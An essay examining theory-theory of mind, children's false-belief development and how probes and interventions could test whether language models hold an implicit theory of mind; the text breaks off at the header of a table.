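# Do Language Models Hold an Implicit Theory of Mind? Theory-Theory and the Evidence

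## Theory-theory and the question it raises about language models

Theory-theory is the view that people understand one another by applying a theory, a set of general principles about how beliefs, desires and other unobservable states cause behaviour. Philosophers proposed it as an account of human adults, and psychologists then used it to explain how children come to understand other people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now often give correct answers to the questions that psychologists devised to test this understanding in children. It is harder to test whether the models use anything like a theory to produce those answers.

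The standard example is a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in cupboard X and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to cupboard Y. When Maxi comes back for his chocolate, where will he look? The right answer is cupboard X, because he did not see the move and still believes the chocolate is there. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told stories of this form to children aged three to nine in a 1983 study, whose abstract appears in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Psychologists call this a false-belief task, a test of predicting what someone will think or do when their belief about the situation is wrong. If Maxi's belief were true, a child could answer correctly by naming the place where the chocolate is, without considering what Maxi believes.

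The answer "cupboard X" does not show how the answerer arrived at it. Bloom and German (2000) pointed out that the task demands much more than an idea of belief, because a child also has to follow two characters through a story, work out that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now. A child who understands belief might therefore fail. A child might also succeed with a rule that does not mention belief, such as "people look for things where they left them". Children start to pass some time after their fourth birthday, and Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, describes two camps who accept that finding but disagree about what changes inside the child. Empiricists hold that the children have just acquired a concept of belief, while nativists hold that they already had one and something else kept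 them from using it.

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and other mental states. Mindreading is the ability to attribute such states to others or to oneself, by whatever means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised November 2025), mindreading is usually taken to require representing attitudes such as belief and desire, representing their contents (*that the chocolate is in X*), and appreciating how the attitudes bear on one another. Theory-theory is the claim that mindreading works by applying a theory of how unobserved mental states cause behaviour. Psychologists often call the ability itself "theory of mind", which builds one explanation of it into its name. The philosopher Adam Morton introduced the name "theory theory" in 1980 as a reminder that the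 claim is itself a theory, and not an obviously true one.

### Why philosophers called it a theory

The case for calling everyday reasoning about beliefs a theory rests largely on two thought experiments. The label needs defending because nobody learns this reasoning from a textbook, and to most people "Maxi thinks it's in the cupboard" does not sound like science.

Wilfrid Sellars set out his account in the 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He imagined ancestors who could talk about public objects and one another's behaviour, and could say that an utterance was true or what it meant, but had no notion of a thought as something going on inside a person. One of them, a genius called Jones, notices that people act intelligently even when they are not talking out loud. He proposes that inner episodes resembling speech lie behind intelligent behaviour. When a hungry person says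 "Here is an edible object" and eats it, Jones holds that the real cause of the eating, given the hunger, is an inner utterance of that sentence. The same inner utterance can occur when the person says nothing aloud. Jones limits the comparison with speech by adding that no hidden tongue moves and the inner utterance makes no sound.

Jones's theory has the form of a scientific theory as Sellars describes one. The kinetic theory of gases explains measurable pressure and temperature by supposing that there are molecules that follow a few principles. Jones likewise explains people's behaviour by supposing that they have thoughts. He then teaches his fellows to use the theory. Tom watches Dick and concludes from his behaviour that Dick is thinking that it will rain, and Dick can conclude the same about himself from the same evidence. Jones applauds Dick's correct self-descriptions and frowns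 on the wrong ones until Dick can report his thoughts without first observing his own behaviour. Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* restates the story as a conditional argument that if people with certain linguistic resources learned a certain theory and went through a certain training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. Sellars claimed only that the contrast between theory and observation helps clarify concepts of thinking, and he thought it misleading to say outright that they are theoretical concepts.

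*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) made the comparison more exact with the example of a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body: Y set a bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they understand the names because the story specifies three roles and gives a name to whoever fills each. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard fill those roles, in that order, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

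Mental words, on Lewis's account, get their meaning in the same way, and the story that introduces them is common sense. Collect the platitudes that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, about how mental states relate to what people perceive, to what they do and to one another. Most have a common form: someone in a given combination of mental states who receives a given stimulus will tend to go into certain further states and to behave in certain ways. Join the platitudes into one long sentence and write it as

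T(belief, desire, pain, …)

Then replace each mental word by a variable, which leaves T(x₁, x₂, x₃, …), a sentence with no mental words in it. Belief, desire, pain and the rest are whatever states uniquely make that sentence true:

(belief, desire, pain, …) = the one sequence (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) such that T(x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

It follows that nobody can define "belief" on its own. The word stands for a position in a network, so the definitions of all the mental words succeed or fail together. Lewis required only that most of the platitudes be true, which leaves room for some mistakes in common sense.

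Lewis did not think that anyone had invented folk psychology in this way. He called Sellars's story a good myth, in the sense that our words for mental states have the meanings they would have if it were true. He admitted that he had not tested this hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that his own philosophical position probably coloured his sense of what ordinary people consider platitudes, and that his intuitions are a poor guide to what they believe.

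Another gap in the argument matters more for the question about language models. Lewis was writing about what mental words mean. Someone could accept his account and still wonder whether people use its principles in their thinking when they predict where Maxi will look. Theory-theory, as psychologists use the term, adds the claim that people do use them to make such predictions.

### Maxi's search, derived

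A small specimen shows what such principles would have to accomplish. Four are enough for Maxi:

1. *Perception.* If someone sees that something is so, or hears it from a person they trust, they come to believe it.
2. *Ignorance.* If someone neither sees an event nor hears about it nor works it out, the event does not change what they believe.
3. *Persistence.* People keep a belief until something changes it.
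4. *Action.* If someone wants a thing and believes that doing A will get it, then, other things being equal, they do A.

Maxi put the chocolate in X and saw it there, so by Perception he believed it was in X. His mother moved it while he was out, and nobody told him, so by Ignorance the move did not change his belief. By Persistence he still has that belief when he returns. He therefore believes that opening X will get him the chocolate. He wants the chocolate, so by Action he opens X.

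This derivation never uses the fact that the chocolate is in Y after the move. The principles also yield predictions for variations of the story. If Maxi watches the move through a glass door, then by Perception he believes the chocolate is in Y, and he looks there. If he no longer wants chocolate, he still believes it is in X but does not look for it. The rival rule "people look for things where they last saw them" yields the same predictions for the original story (X) and the glass door (Y). But it gives the wrong answer if Maxi's sister telephones to say that the chocolate is now in Y, because he will look in Y even though he last saw it in X. One could extend the rule to cover telephone calls, letters and lies, but at some point applying it would amount to keeping track of what Maxi believes.

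This example is crude, and on some accounts all of folk psychology is too. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whose 2025 book *Explaining Our Actions* the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that beliefs and desires explain habits, fast skilled performance and much emotional behaviour poorly. Maxi, for example, might open Y out of habit. This does not count against the idea that people *use* such a theory, since they can use one that is partly false.

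### How a language model comes to answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write a reply, it picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Modern language models are neural networks, so the computation consists of many simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of weights.

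The weights start out close to random. During training, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text. At each point, the network computes probabilities for the next piece of text. An algorithm compares these with the actual next piece and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that piece more probable. Suppose the text reads "Maxi had not seen his mother move the chocolate, so he went straight to the", and the next words name the old cupboard. If the network gives high probability to the new cupboard, the error is large, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to correct it. Nobody tells the network that Maxi has a belief. Developers then train the network further, using examples and ratings of good answers, to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions.

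Learning to predict text thus puts some pressure on a network to get people's beliefs right, since stories are full of people who act on their beliefs. Training rewards the right word, however the network's weights produce it.

### Three versions of theory-theory, and what each would mean for such a system

Theory-theorists disagree about where the theory comes from and what form it takes, so their accounts lead to different expectations about a network that has learned from text.

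On one view, the theory sits in a *module*, a mental mechanism that deals only with minds. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that such a mechanism is largely sealed off from the rest of what a person knows, which makes it fast, and that damage can disable it while leaving other abilities intact. Many modularists hold that the module is inborn and that experience merely triggers and tunes it. Others, including the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, think that people acquire it from their culture, much as they learn to read. A language model has no inborn module for beliefs, because developers design the network's general layout but do not build the concept of belief into it. It could still acquire one. In that case, researchers would expect to find a fairly compact set of components that respond to stories about what people think, and removing them would impair the model's answers about belief but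 not its answers about, say, geography.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues proposed instead that the child is a kind of scientist, who builds a theory of mind from evidence and revises it when it fails. *Theory Theory To The Max*, a critical discussion, quotes her claim that scientists and children employ the same "particularly powerful and flexible set of cognitive devices". Leslie (2000) separated this from a much weaker claim, that people acquire commonsense theories in the sense of abstract knowledge and opinion about some subject, such as ghosts or the heavenly bodies. A language model could satisfy the weak claim without the strong one. Training does correct errors against evidence, which is a little like what scientists do. But a network in this kind of training does not choose its evidence or run experiments, whereas the children in Gopnik's account experiment as well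 as observe. If such training leaves the network with abstract knowledge of how beliefs work, it has a theory in Leslie's weak sense.

A third group, which includes Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith, drops the idea that the theory is a list of laws. They suggest that people understand others by using a *model*, in the sense that a planetarium is a model of the sky. The relations between its parts resemble those in the thing it models. (This sense of "model" is unrelated to the one in "language model".) People can run the model forwards to predict what Fred will do when he finds the café closed, or use it to explain why he went there. This version of the theory fits a neural network most easily. We should not expect to find "people keep a belief until something changes it" written among billions of weights, but we might find a structure in the network's computations with separate parts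 for Maxi's belief and the chocolate's real location. The part for his belief would change when Maxi sees something and stay the same when he does not.

A predictor could also give right answers without a theory. Simulation theory, the main rival of theory-theory, holds that people predict others by using their own minds as a stand-in. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, explain the difference with an aeroplane. An engineer can predict how a new plane will fly by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by testing a scale model in a wind tunnel. Simulation is like the second method. To predict Maxi, people use their own capacity for making decisions, disconnected from action, and feed it Maxi's beliefs and desires instead of their own. Stich and Nichols think this proposal is very implausible for humans. For a language model, it is unclear what simulation would even involve, because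 it requires the predictor to have its own decision-making system that resembles Maxi's.

The philosopher Daniel Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis fits language models more closely. Hutto holds that people become competent in folk psychology through stories about people who act for reasons, and that this competence gets its structure from patterns in the stories, not from rules stored in the brain. A language model is trained on more such stories than any person has read or heard. Søren Overgaard and John Michael have objected that a child who learns from stories this way must acquire a theory of mind by doing so. The same objection could be made to the claim that a language model has *only* picked up patterns in text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes whatever skill the models have to linguistic regularities rather than to a pre-existing theory. That is surely right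 about where the skill comes from, but it leaves open whether learning those regularities has produced a theory in the network.

### Two answers to test, and the means of testing them

Language models may have acquired an implicit theory of mind that they apply across stories. If so, the same internal states would represent what a character believes whatever the story is about, and the model would combine them with the character's desires to predict what the character will do. Alternatively, a model might have no coherent theory and have learned separate regularities for stories about moved objects, mislabelled boxes and gossip, each good enough for its own kind of text. A model could also have a common core supplemented by many of these separate regularities.

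Test scores are not enough to choose between these answers. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 did about as well as people at understanding irony but worse at recognising a faux pas. Such uneven results fit the patchwork better than they fit a single theory, but they are weak evidence because recognising a faux pas takes more than understanding beliefs. More generally, for any successful performance, someone can propose an explanation that doesn't involve a theory of mind, a difficulty that researchers on animal minds call the logical problem.

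Asking the model does not help much either. A chatbot asked how beliefs and desires lead to action will write a competent paragraph, and could probably add one on Lewis, because its training text contains many such paragraphs, along with discussions of Maxi himself. But stating the principles of folk psychology is different from using them, which means making predictions through a process that depends on those principles or on internal states that play their role. A student could recite all four principles above and still carelessly predict that Maxi will look in cupboard Y, while a five-year-old who could not state any of them predicts that he will look in X. Stich and Nichols think most human abilities are normally like the child's, relying on a tacit theory whose contents its users can seldom state.

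Researchers who want to know whether a language model uses such principles therefore look inside it. As the network processes a text, each of its successive stages, or *layers*, computes a list of several thousand numbers for every word, called *activations*. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations depend on the text, so if the network keeps any record of Maxi's belief as the story unfolds, it has to be in the activations.

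A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. They might write a thousand stories, in half of which the character believes that the object is in X and in half of which the character believes that it is in Y, and record the activations a₁, …, aₙ at one layer at the end of each story. They then fit a formula

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

so that the score comes out positive for one group and negative for the other, and try it on stories that played no part in the fitting. If it sorts these correctly, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. The information need not be about belief. If the character always believes in the cupboard that the story mentions first, the probe may have learned to read the order of mention. The philosopher Marc Slors has warned of a similar slip in the study of human beings, where a theorist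 describes some process in terms of a model of mindreading and then takes features of the model for features of the process. A probe can also read information that the network never uses in forming its answer.

An *intervention* addresses this last problem by changing the activations and observing how the network's answers change. Researchers run the network on the original story, where the right answer is X, and on the version with the glass door, where it is Y. They then copy a chosen set of activations from the glass-door run into the original run and let the computation continue. If those activations encode Maxi's belief and the network uses them, the answer should switch from X to Y, even though in the text Maxi is still out of the room and unaware of the move. The chocolate is in Y in both versions, so the answer to "Where is the chocolate?" should not change. If it also changes, the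 researchers have altered something else instead of, or in addition to, Maxi's belief.

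## How children are said to build a theory of mind

Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992 that a child's understanding of other people is a theory in much the same sense as an astronomer's understanding of the planets. Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff extended the argument to other subjects in a 1997 book. Whereas Lewis had started from the meanings of mental words, these psychologists started from the features that distinguish scientific theories from habits or stocks of useful facts, and tried to show that children's understanding of minds has those features too. They also likened scientists to children. *Theory Theory To The Max* quotes Gopnik's suggestion that "the greatness of individual scientists would literally come from their childishness".

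### The features of a theory

Some of these features are structural. A theory explains what people can observe through things they cannot observe, and its concepts depend on one another, so changing one affects the rest. It also makes claims about causes and about what exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these features static because a theory has them at any given moment. The four principles that predicted Maxi's search fit this description, while a single rule such as "people go back to the cupboard they used last" does not.

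A theory also lets the person who holds it predict what will happen, including in cases unlike the ones it came from, and explain what has happened. It affects how that person interprets evidence, and someone with a firm theory may wrongly dismiss or misremember an observation that conflicts with it.

Theories also change in a recognisable way. Scientists who meet counter-evidence often ignore it at first, or blame the measurement. If it keeps turning up, they add special assumptions to save the old theory, and a better idea may first appear as one of these additions. The astronomer Tycho Brahe, for instance, had the other planets circle the sun but kept the sun circling the earth. Much of the case that children build a theory of mind, rather than being born with one, depends on this pattern of change, because an inborn module could have all the other features of a theory.

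### From desire to belief

At around 18 months, children begin to grasp that different people want different things. Betty Repacholi and Gopnik demonstrated this in 1997 with crackers and raw broccoli. An experimenter tasted both, showed that she liked the broccoli and disliked the crackers, and held out her hand for more. The 14-month-olds gave her crackers, which they preferred themselves, while the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli. *Learning to reason about desires*, an infant training study, treats this as a significant conceptual shift.

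A theory of mind that includes only desires predicts what people do rather well. People who want chocolate usually go where the chocolate is, because most of their beliefs are true. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) explains that a child can think of a desire as an urge directed at something in the world. To understand belief, the child must also grasp that people carry a representation of the world, and that this representation can differ from the world itself.

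On Gopnik and Wellman's account, three-year-olds are partway between the two theories. They talk about what people think but seldom use it to predict what people will do. In a 1989 study by Karen Bartsch and Wellman, some three-year-olds explained why a character searched in the wrong place by saying what she thought, although children of that age commonly fail to predict such a search. Gopnik and Wellman took this as a sign that children first use belief to explain odd cases after the fact, while still predicting actions from desire. Later experiments have raised doubts about whether explaining is easier than predicting.

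The most striking resistance to counter-evidence concerns the child's own mind. An experimenter shows a child a crayon box and asks what is inside. The child says "crayons", opens it and finds sweets. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was in the box before looking, and many three-year-olds answer "sweets". They have excellent evidence against this answer, since they said "crayons" aloud a minute earlier, but a theory without false beliefs has no room for it. (Gopnik concluded that people know their own beliefs through the same theory that they apply to others.)

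In a third task, children handle a sponge that looks just like a rock, and the experimenter asks what it looks like and what it really is. Three-year-olds often give the same answer to both questions. Gopnik and Janet Astington reported in 1988 that children who did well on this appearance-reality task also tended to do well on the other two, which asked about someone else's false belief and the child's own earlier one. To explain the connection, theory-theorists point out that all three tasks require the idea that something can seem other than it is. If children learned a separate rule for each task, there would be no particular reason for them to learn the rules at about the same age. However, general growth in memory, language or self-control could also make performance on all three improve together.

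### The change between three and five

By 1998 psychologists had run many false-belief experiments, and the results were so mixed that some doubted there was an age trend. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies containing 591 conditions. Each condition was one group of children given one version of the task. Their main analysis used the 362 better-controlled conditions that asked about someone else's belief.

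At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer about 80% of the time. They were right half the time at 44 months and about 75% of the time at 56 months, with each additional year of age multiplying the odds of a right answer by 2.94. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a confused child would be right half the time. Children up to about 41 months did significantly worse than that. They consistently named the object's real location, as they would if they predicted people's actions from what those people wanted and what was true.

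Many details of the task did not affect how well children performed. They did equally well whether Maxi was a doll, a drawing or a real person, and whether the experimenter asked where he would look or what he would think. They also judged their own past beliefs no better than other people's, in a comparison of 117 conditions about the self with 118 similar ones about someone else. Wellman and colleagues argued that if none of these variations matters, children's answers probably depend on what all the versions test, which is the child's conception of belief.

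Children did better when Maxi's mother moved the chocolate to trick him, when the children moved it themselves, when it was gone by the time they answered, or when the experimenter stated or drew what Maxi believed. A trick raised a typical 44-month-old's chance of a right answer from 50% to 66%. Scores also varied by country. At the age when American children scored 50%, Australian children scored 69% and Japanese children 40%. But all these factors affected older and younger children about equally. Even with a trick, an absent object and an explicit statement of the belief combined, the researchers' model predicted that children would score reliably above chance only from 40 months.

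These results count against the simplest version of the view that three-year-olds already have a concept of belief but the task prevents them from using it. On that view, an easier task should help the youngest children most and lift them above chance. Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, replied that the meta-analysis makes no theoretical progress on the mechanisms underlying the development. A demand shared by every version of the task would delay success on all of them, just as a missing concept would.

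Executive function may be one such demand. It includes abilities such as holding back a first response and keeping several things in mind, and a child who answers "cupboard X" has to hold back the real location. Devine and Hughes's *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between the two, of similar strength across cultures. Children might need these abilities either to express a concept of belief or to acquire one, and the association is consistent with both.

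Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed*, attributed younger children's failures to the "curse of knowledge", a tendency to let one's own knowledge bias one's judgement of what less-informed people think. They tested 230 children aged three to six and concluded that younger children were just as likely to pass as older ones when the task did not require them to overcome this bias. This challenges the meta-analysis more directly, since it removes the age difference itself. One way to remove the bias is to keep children from knowing where the object is, but this also removes the wrong answer that a desire theory would give them. Wellman and colleagues left out conditions in which nobody could say whether the character's belief was true or false.

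### Infants' looks

All these tasks require the child to answer a question, so researchers who suspect that the concept of belief is present much earlier measure infants' gaze instead. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person who had not seen a toy move reached for its actual location than when she reached for the old one. The infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief. If so, children have the concept much earlier than Gopnik and Wellman proposed, and it becomes harder to argue that they spend their preschool years constructing it. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes the disagreement that followed. Some researchers take these gaze patterns as evidence that infants already have the concept of belief. Others think that a heuristic, or a simpler concept that usually gives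 the same results, could explain them.

A growing number of laboratories have since failed to reproduce such results, sometimes even with adults. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a large multi-laboratory study, therefore tested the more basic ability to tell knowledge from ignorance, by measuring whether people's eyes anticipate different actions from a character who knows the relevant facts and one who does not. It found clear evidence of this in 703 adults, but the results for 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, were less conclusive. The toddlers may have understood more than their eye movements showed, and the study did not test false belief. Still, a child who understands false belief should presumably also be able to tell knowledge from ignorance, so the uncertain toddler results weaken the case that infants understand false belief.

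### What training changes

If children build their theory from evidence, more evidence should speed up its development, and evidence about one concept should affect the others. Slaughter and Gopnik (1996), in *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind*, tested both predictions on three-year-olds who had failed a false-belief task. Over two weeks, they trained one group on belief, using tasks with feedback, and a second group in the same way on desire and perception. A control group worked on number conservation, the principle that rearranging a row of counters does not change how many there are.

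Both groups trained on mental states, including the one trained on desire and perception, did better than the control group on a later false-belief test. A second experiment repeated the result and found improvement on several other standard tests. Meltzoff and Gopnik add that training on belief, in this study and a later one, helped children understand the appearance-reality distinction and where beliefs come from.

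This is the best evidence here that the concepts depend on one another, since the control group had as much contact with experimenters and their questions. But perception is closely related to belief. A child who has learned to attend to what Maxi saw needs little else to answer correctly, and might do so by learning a new rule about seeing, without forming a new concept of belief.

The findings also challenge the view that three-year-olds lack only processing capacity, because two weeks of questions about desires and perceptions should do little to improve a child's self-control. Westra, who accepts for the sake of argument that infants have the concept, concedes that executive abilities alone may not explain the effects of training and social experience. His revised nativism gives a larger role to children's growing skill in conversation.

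Observation alone does not seem to be enough, however. *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003) reports that three-year-olds did not get better at understanding false beliefs when they simply encountered deceptive objects without accompanying talk. They improved when an adult discussed the objects with them from shifting points of view, even without words such as "think". Children who had no deceptive objects also improved after practising the kind of sentence people use to report beliefs, in which one clause contains another ("she thinks *that it's a rock*"). If children learned simply by revising theories to fit evidence, as the comparison with scientists suggests, the deceptive objects should have had some effect by themselves. Gopnik could answer that conversation is also evidence, or that it directs attention to the evidence. Either answer gives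 language a larger role in the child's theory than the comparison with a lone experimenter suggests.

### Theory change as Bayesian learning

The comparison with science did not explain how a child's mind could turn evidence into a new theory. In *Reconstructing constructivism*, Gopnik and Wellman propose an explanation based on probabilistic causal models and Bayesian learning. A probabilistic causal model is a map of what affects what, with a probability attached to each connection. In a model of other people, what someone sees affects what they believe, and their beliefs and desires together affect what they do. A Bayesian learner has a degree of confidence in each candidate model and shifts its confidence towards the models that made its observations more likely. Gopnik and Wellman think such learning explains how children acquire both specific hypotheses and more general frameworks,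 such as the assumption that inner states cause actions.

Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, took a rational approach of this kind to false belief. The following example is a simple illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about where people will look for things:

- R: people act on how things are, so they go where the object is.
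- S: people act on what they have seen, so they go where they last saw it.

R is the simpler hypothesis, since it does not require the learner to keep track of what each person has seen, and the learner begins with 95% confidence in it. The odds of S against R are therefore 1 to 19. People are also unpredictable, so whichever hypothesis is true, they go to the place it predicts only 80% of the time and to the other place 20% of the time. After each observation, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

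new odds of S against R = old odds × (probability of the observation if S is true ÷ probability of the observation if R is true)

If nothing has moved, the two hypotheses make the same prediction, so the ratio is 1 and the learner's confidence doesn't change. If something has moved without the person seeing it, and the person goes to the old place, that observation has a probability of 0.8 under S and 0.2 under R, so the odds for S rise by a factor of 4. If the person goes to the new place instead, the odds fall by the same factor.

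| What the learner sees | Odds are multiplied by | Odds of S against R | Confidence in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| A hundred searches in which nothing had moved | 1 | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| After an unseen move, a person goes to the old place | 4 | 4 : 19 | 17% |
| Another goes to the old place | 4 | 16 : 19 | 46% |
| Another goes to the new place | ¼ | 4 : 19 | 17% |
| Another goes to the old place | 4 | 16 : 19 | 46% |
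| Another goes to the old place | 4 | 64 : 19 | 77% |
| Another goes to the old place | 4 | 256 : 19 | 93% |

To predict where Maxi will search, the learner weights each hypothesis's prediction by its confidence in that hypothesis. At the start, the probability that Maxi looks in the old cupboard is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. By the end, it is 0.93 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.76.

The hundred ordinary searches give the learner no evidence about which hypothesis is right, which may be why a child can watch people find their belongings every day and still fail the task. The learner's resistance to counter-evidence is also reasonable. After the first mistaken search, the learner is still 83% confident in R and attributes the search to human unpredictability, much as a scientist with a well-supported theory would treat a single odd measurement.

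However, the example assumes that the learner already has both hypotheses and only has to choose between them. Bayes' rule does not explain how the learner came up with S, which is the hard part of inventing a theory. A nativist could accept the whole calculation and add that children are born with both hypotheses. Developmental psychologists would need to explain how children build new hypotheses from the concepts they have.

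### Seeing or believing

Neither hypothesis in the example mentions belief. S is the rule that failed when Maxi's sister telephoned, and a learner who relied on it would also be wrong about anyone else who had heard about a move without seeing it.

The psychologist William Fabricius thinks that most children between about four and six assume that people with full perceptual access to a scene will act successfully and that people without it will make a mistake. This rule gives the right answer for Maxi. It would also explain why children often start to fail easy questions about *true* beliefs at around the time they pass false-belief tasks. Suppose Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate to Y, goes out and comes back, and nothing else has changed. His view was interrupted, so a child using the rule would wrongly say that he will look in X.

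Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, think that these children do understand belief and that the question puzzles them because its answer is so obvious. Their earlier experiment made the question more sensible by giving one character in the story a true belief and another a false one. A child who assumes that people act on the facts would answer correctly only about the true belief, and a child using Fabricius's rule only about the false one. Children answered both questions well in the version of the story that should still have misled users of the rule.

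Fabricius pointed out that in the same data, four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 55%, no better than chance, while seven-and-a-half-year-olds scored 90%. Rakoczy and Schidelko reply that his figures include children who had failed a separate false-belief test. Among those who passed it, every age group got at least 75% of the true-belief questions right. This seems the right group to examine, since the puzzle is why children who pass one kind of task fail the other. But the researchers call the analysis exploratory because they had not spelled out the logic of this comparison when they registered their plan. They also acknowledge that children who have the concept may sometimes use the shortcut.

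### What to look for in another learner

Researchers could test whether a different kind of learner is building a theory of mind by first examining its mistakes. A learner with an earlier, simpler theory should do worse than chance on tasks where that theory misleads, as children under three and a half do. Its answers should then improve at about the same time on tasks that look different but require the same new idea. To rule out a general gain in ability, researchers would need comparison tasks that are just as long and complicated but do not involve belief.

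Extra training on desire should also improve the learner's answers about belief, while equally long training on an unrelated subject should not. Informative cases, in which a person's belief differs from the facts, should improve those answers more than a far larger number of ordinary cases. The learner may use the new idea in a few special cases, such as explaining a mistake it failed to predict, before using it generally. Its answers should follow what a character believes even when the belief doesn't come from what the character saw, as when Maxi hears the news by telephone.

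Gopnik regards language models as a way of passing on what people already know, not as learners of this kind. Researchers can still look for these signs in a language model, because they can save copies of the network at intervals during training and control what text it receives, which nobody can do with a child. A network that showed none of the signs might still have acquired a theory in another way, since the signs concern only how a learner arrives at one.

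## What it takes to hold a theory without stating it

A theory can describe what a system does even if the system doesn't use it. Newton's laws describe a planet's path, but the planet does not apply them. Similarly, someone could take any list of answers about Maxi, right or wrong, and write down principles that imply them all. If a language model's answers fit the principles of Perception, Ignorance, Persistence and Action, that shows only that the principles describe the answers.

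In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) trace much of the disagreement about language models to this gap. They ask separately whether a model attributes the same mental states as people do when it reads about the same behaviour, and whether it arrives at them by the same computation. In their analogy, a program could "multiply" by looking up each pair of numbers in a table, to which someone adds the right answer whenever the program fails. Its score would keep rising without any change in its method. Something similar may happen when developers update a commercial model on test questions it got wrong.

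According to Hu and colleagues, researchers who credit models with theory of mind have mostly shown that the models' answers match people's, while those who deny it have mostly used altered questions to argue that models compute their answers differently from people. Both groups could be right. Hu and colleagues want tests to examine the computation, but that requires an account of what it means for a computation to use a theory that the system cannot state.

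Philosophers worked on such an account for grammar. Adults can judge whether a sentence of their language is grammatical even if they cannot state the rules, and many linguists explain this by saying that speakers know the rules tacitly. Martin Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, used the comparison to defend theory-theory against Alvin Goldman, a simulation theorist. Goldman had complained that philosophers' attempts to state the laws of folk psychology were weak, which is odd if everyone uses those laws all the time, and he doubted that four-year-olds could represent them. Davies replied that the same complaints apply to grammar, where few people find them damaging. He accepted that this reply obliges theory-theorists to explain what tacit knowledge of a theory requires beyond giving the answers that follow from it. Otherwise, anyone who gave those answers would tacitly know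 every theory that implies them.

### A hundred sentences and twenty rules

In *Reply*, a chapter on semantic theory and tacit knowledge, Gareth Evans (1981) used a tiny language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*, which combine to form a hundred sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". *Fa* therefore means that John is bald, and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

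Ten names and ten predicates can form a hundred simple sentences. One theory of their meanings could have a hundred rules, one for each sentence. Another could have ten rules for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for combining them, under which a sentence is true if the person named has the property the predicate expresses. Both theories assign the same meanings to the sentences, so a speaker who understands every sentence fits both equally well.

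Evans replied by looking at what causes the understanding. According to Wright's *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project* (1986), Evans held that the theory's basic rules describe a speaker's dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and that the theory must respect the causal structure of the physical states behind those dispositions. If a speaker has a rule for *a*, a single state is causally involved whenever they understand any of the ten sentences that contain *a*.

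This affects how the ability breaks down and how it grows. A speaker who forgets what *a* stands for stops understanding all ten sentences that contain it, and one who discovers that it stands for Jack instead of John revises their understanding of all ten. Someone who already knows the predicates and learns a new name from one sentence can immediately understand nine more. If the speaker had a separate state for each of the hundred sentences, they could gain or lose their understanding of one without the others.

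Davies developed this suggestion into a general criterion, which Heal (1994) summarises in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*. By this criterion, a person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its propositions, a separate element inside them leads causally from premises to conclusions, and if the pattern of causes matches the theory's logical pattern. The criterion doesn't require anything inside the person to resemble a sentence.

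The criterion can also distinguish theories that differ more subtly. Suppose a third theory has no rule for combining names with predicates, because each predicate's rule already covers this (*F* followed by any name means that the bearer of the name is bald). Losing a single name would have the same effect under either theory. But only a speaker with a separate state for combining names with predicates could lose all hundred sentences through damage to one state and still know what every name and predicate meant.

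### Ten beliefs and ten desires

Now suppose that Maxi's chocolate could be in any of ten numbered cupboards, so he may have any of ten beliefs about where it is. He may also have any of ten desires about what to do with it, such as to eat it, hide it, weigh it or give it to his sister. Each of the hundred pairings of a belief with a desire leads to its own prediction, such as that Maxi will open cupboard 3 and eat the chocolate.

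A predictor that handles ten beliefs and ten desires might have a separate rule for each of the hundred combinations. Or it might have ten states for the beliefs, ten for the desires and one mechanism that combines them as the Action principle describes. To find out which, researchers could change one part of the predictor and count the answers that change. For example, they might give the state for "Maxi believes it is in cupboard 3" the effects that the state for cupboard 7 normally has.

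| What the researchers change | Which predictions change | How many |
|---|---|---|
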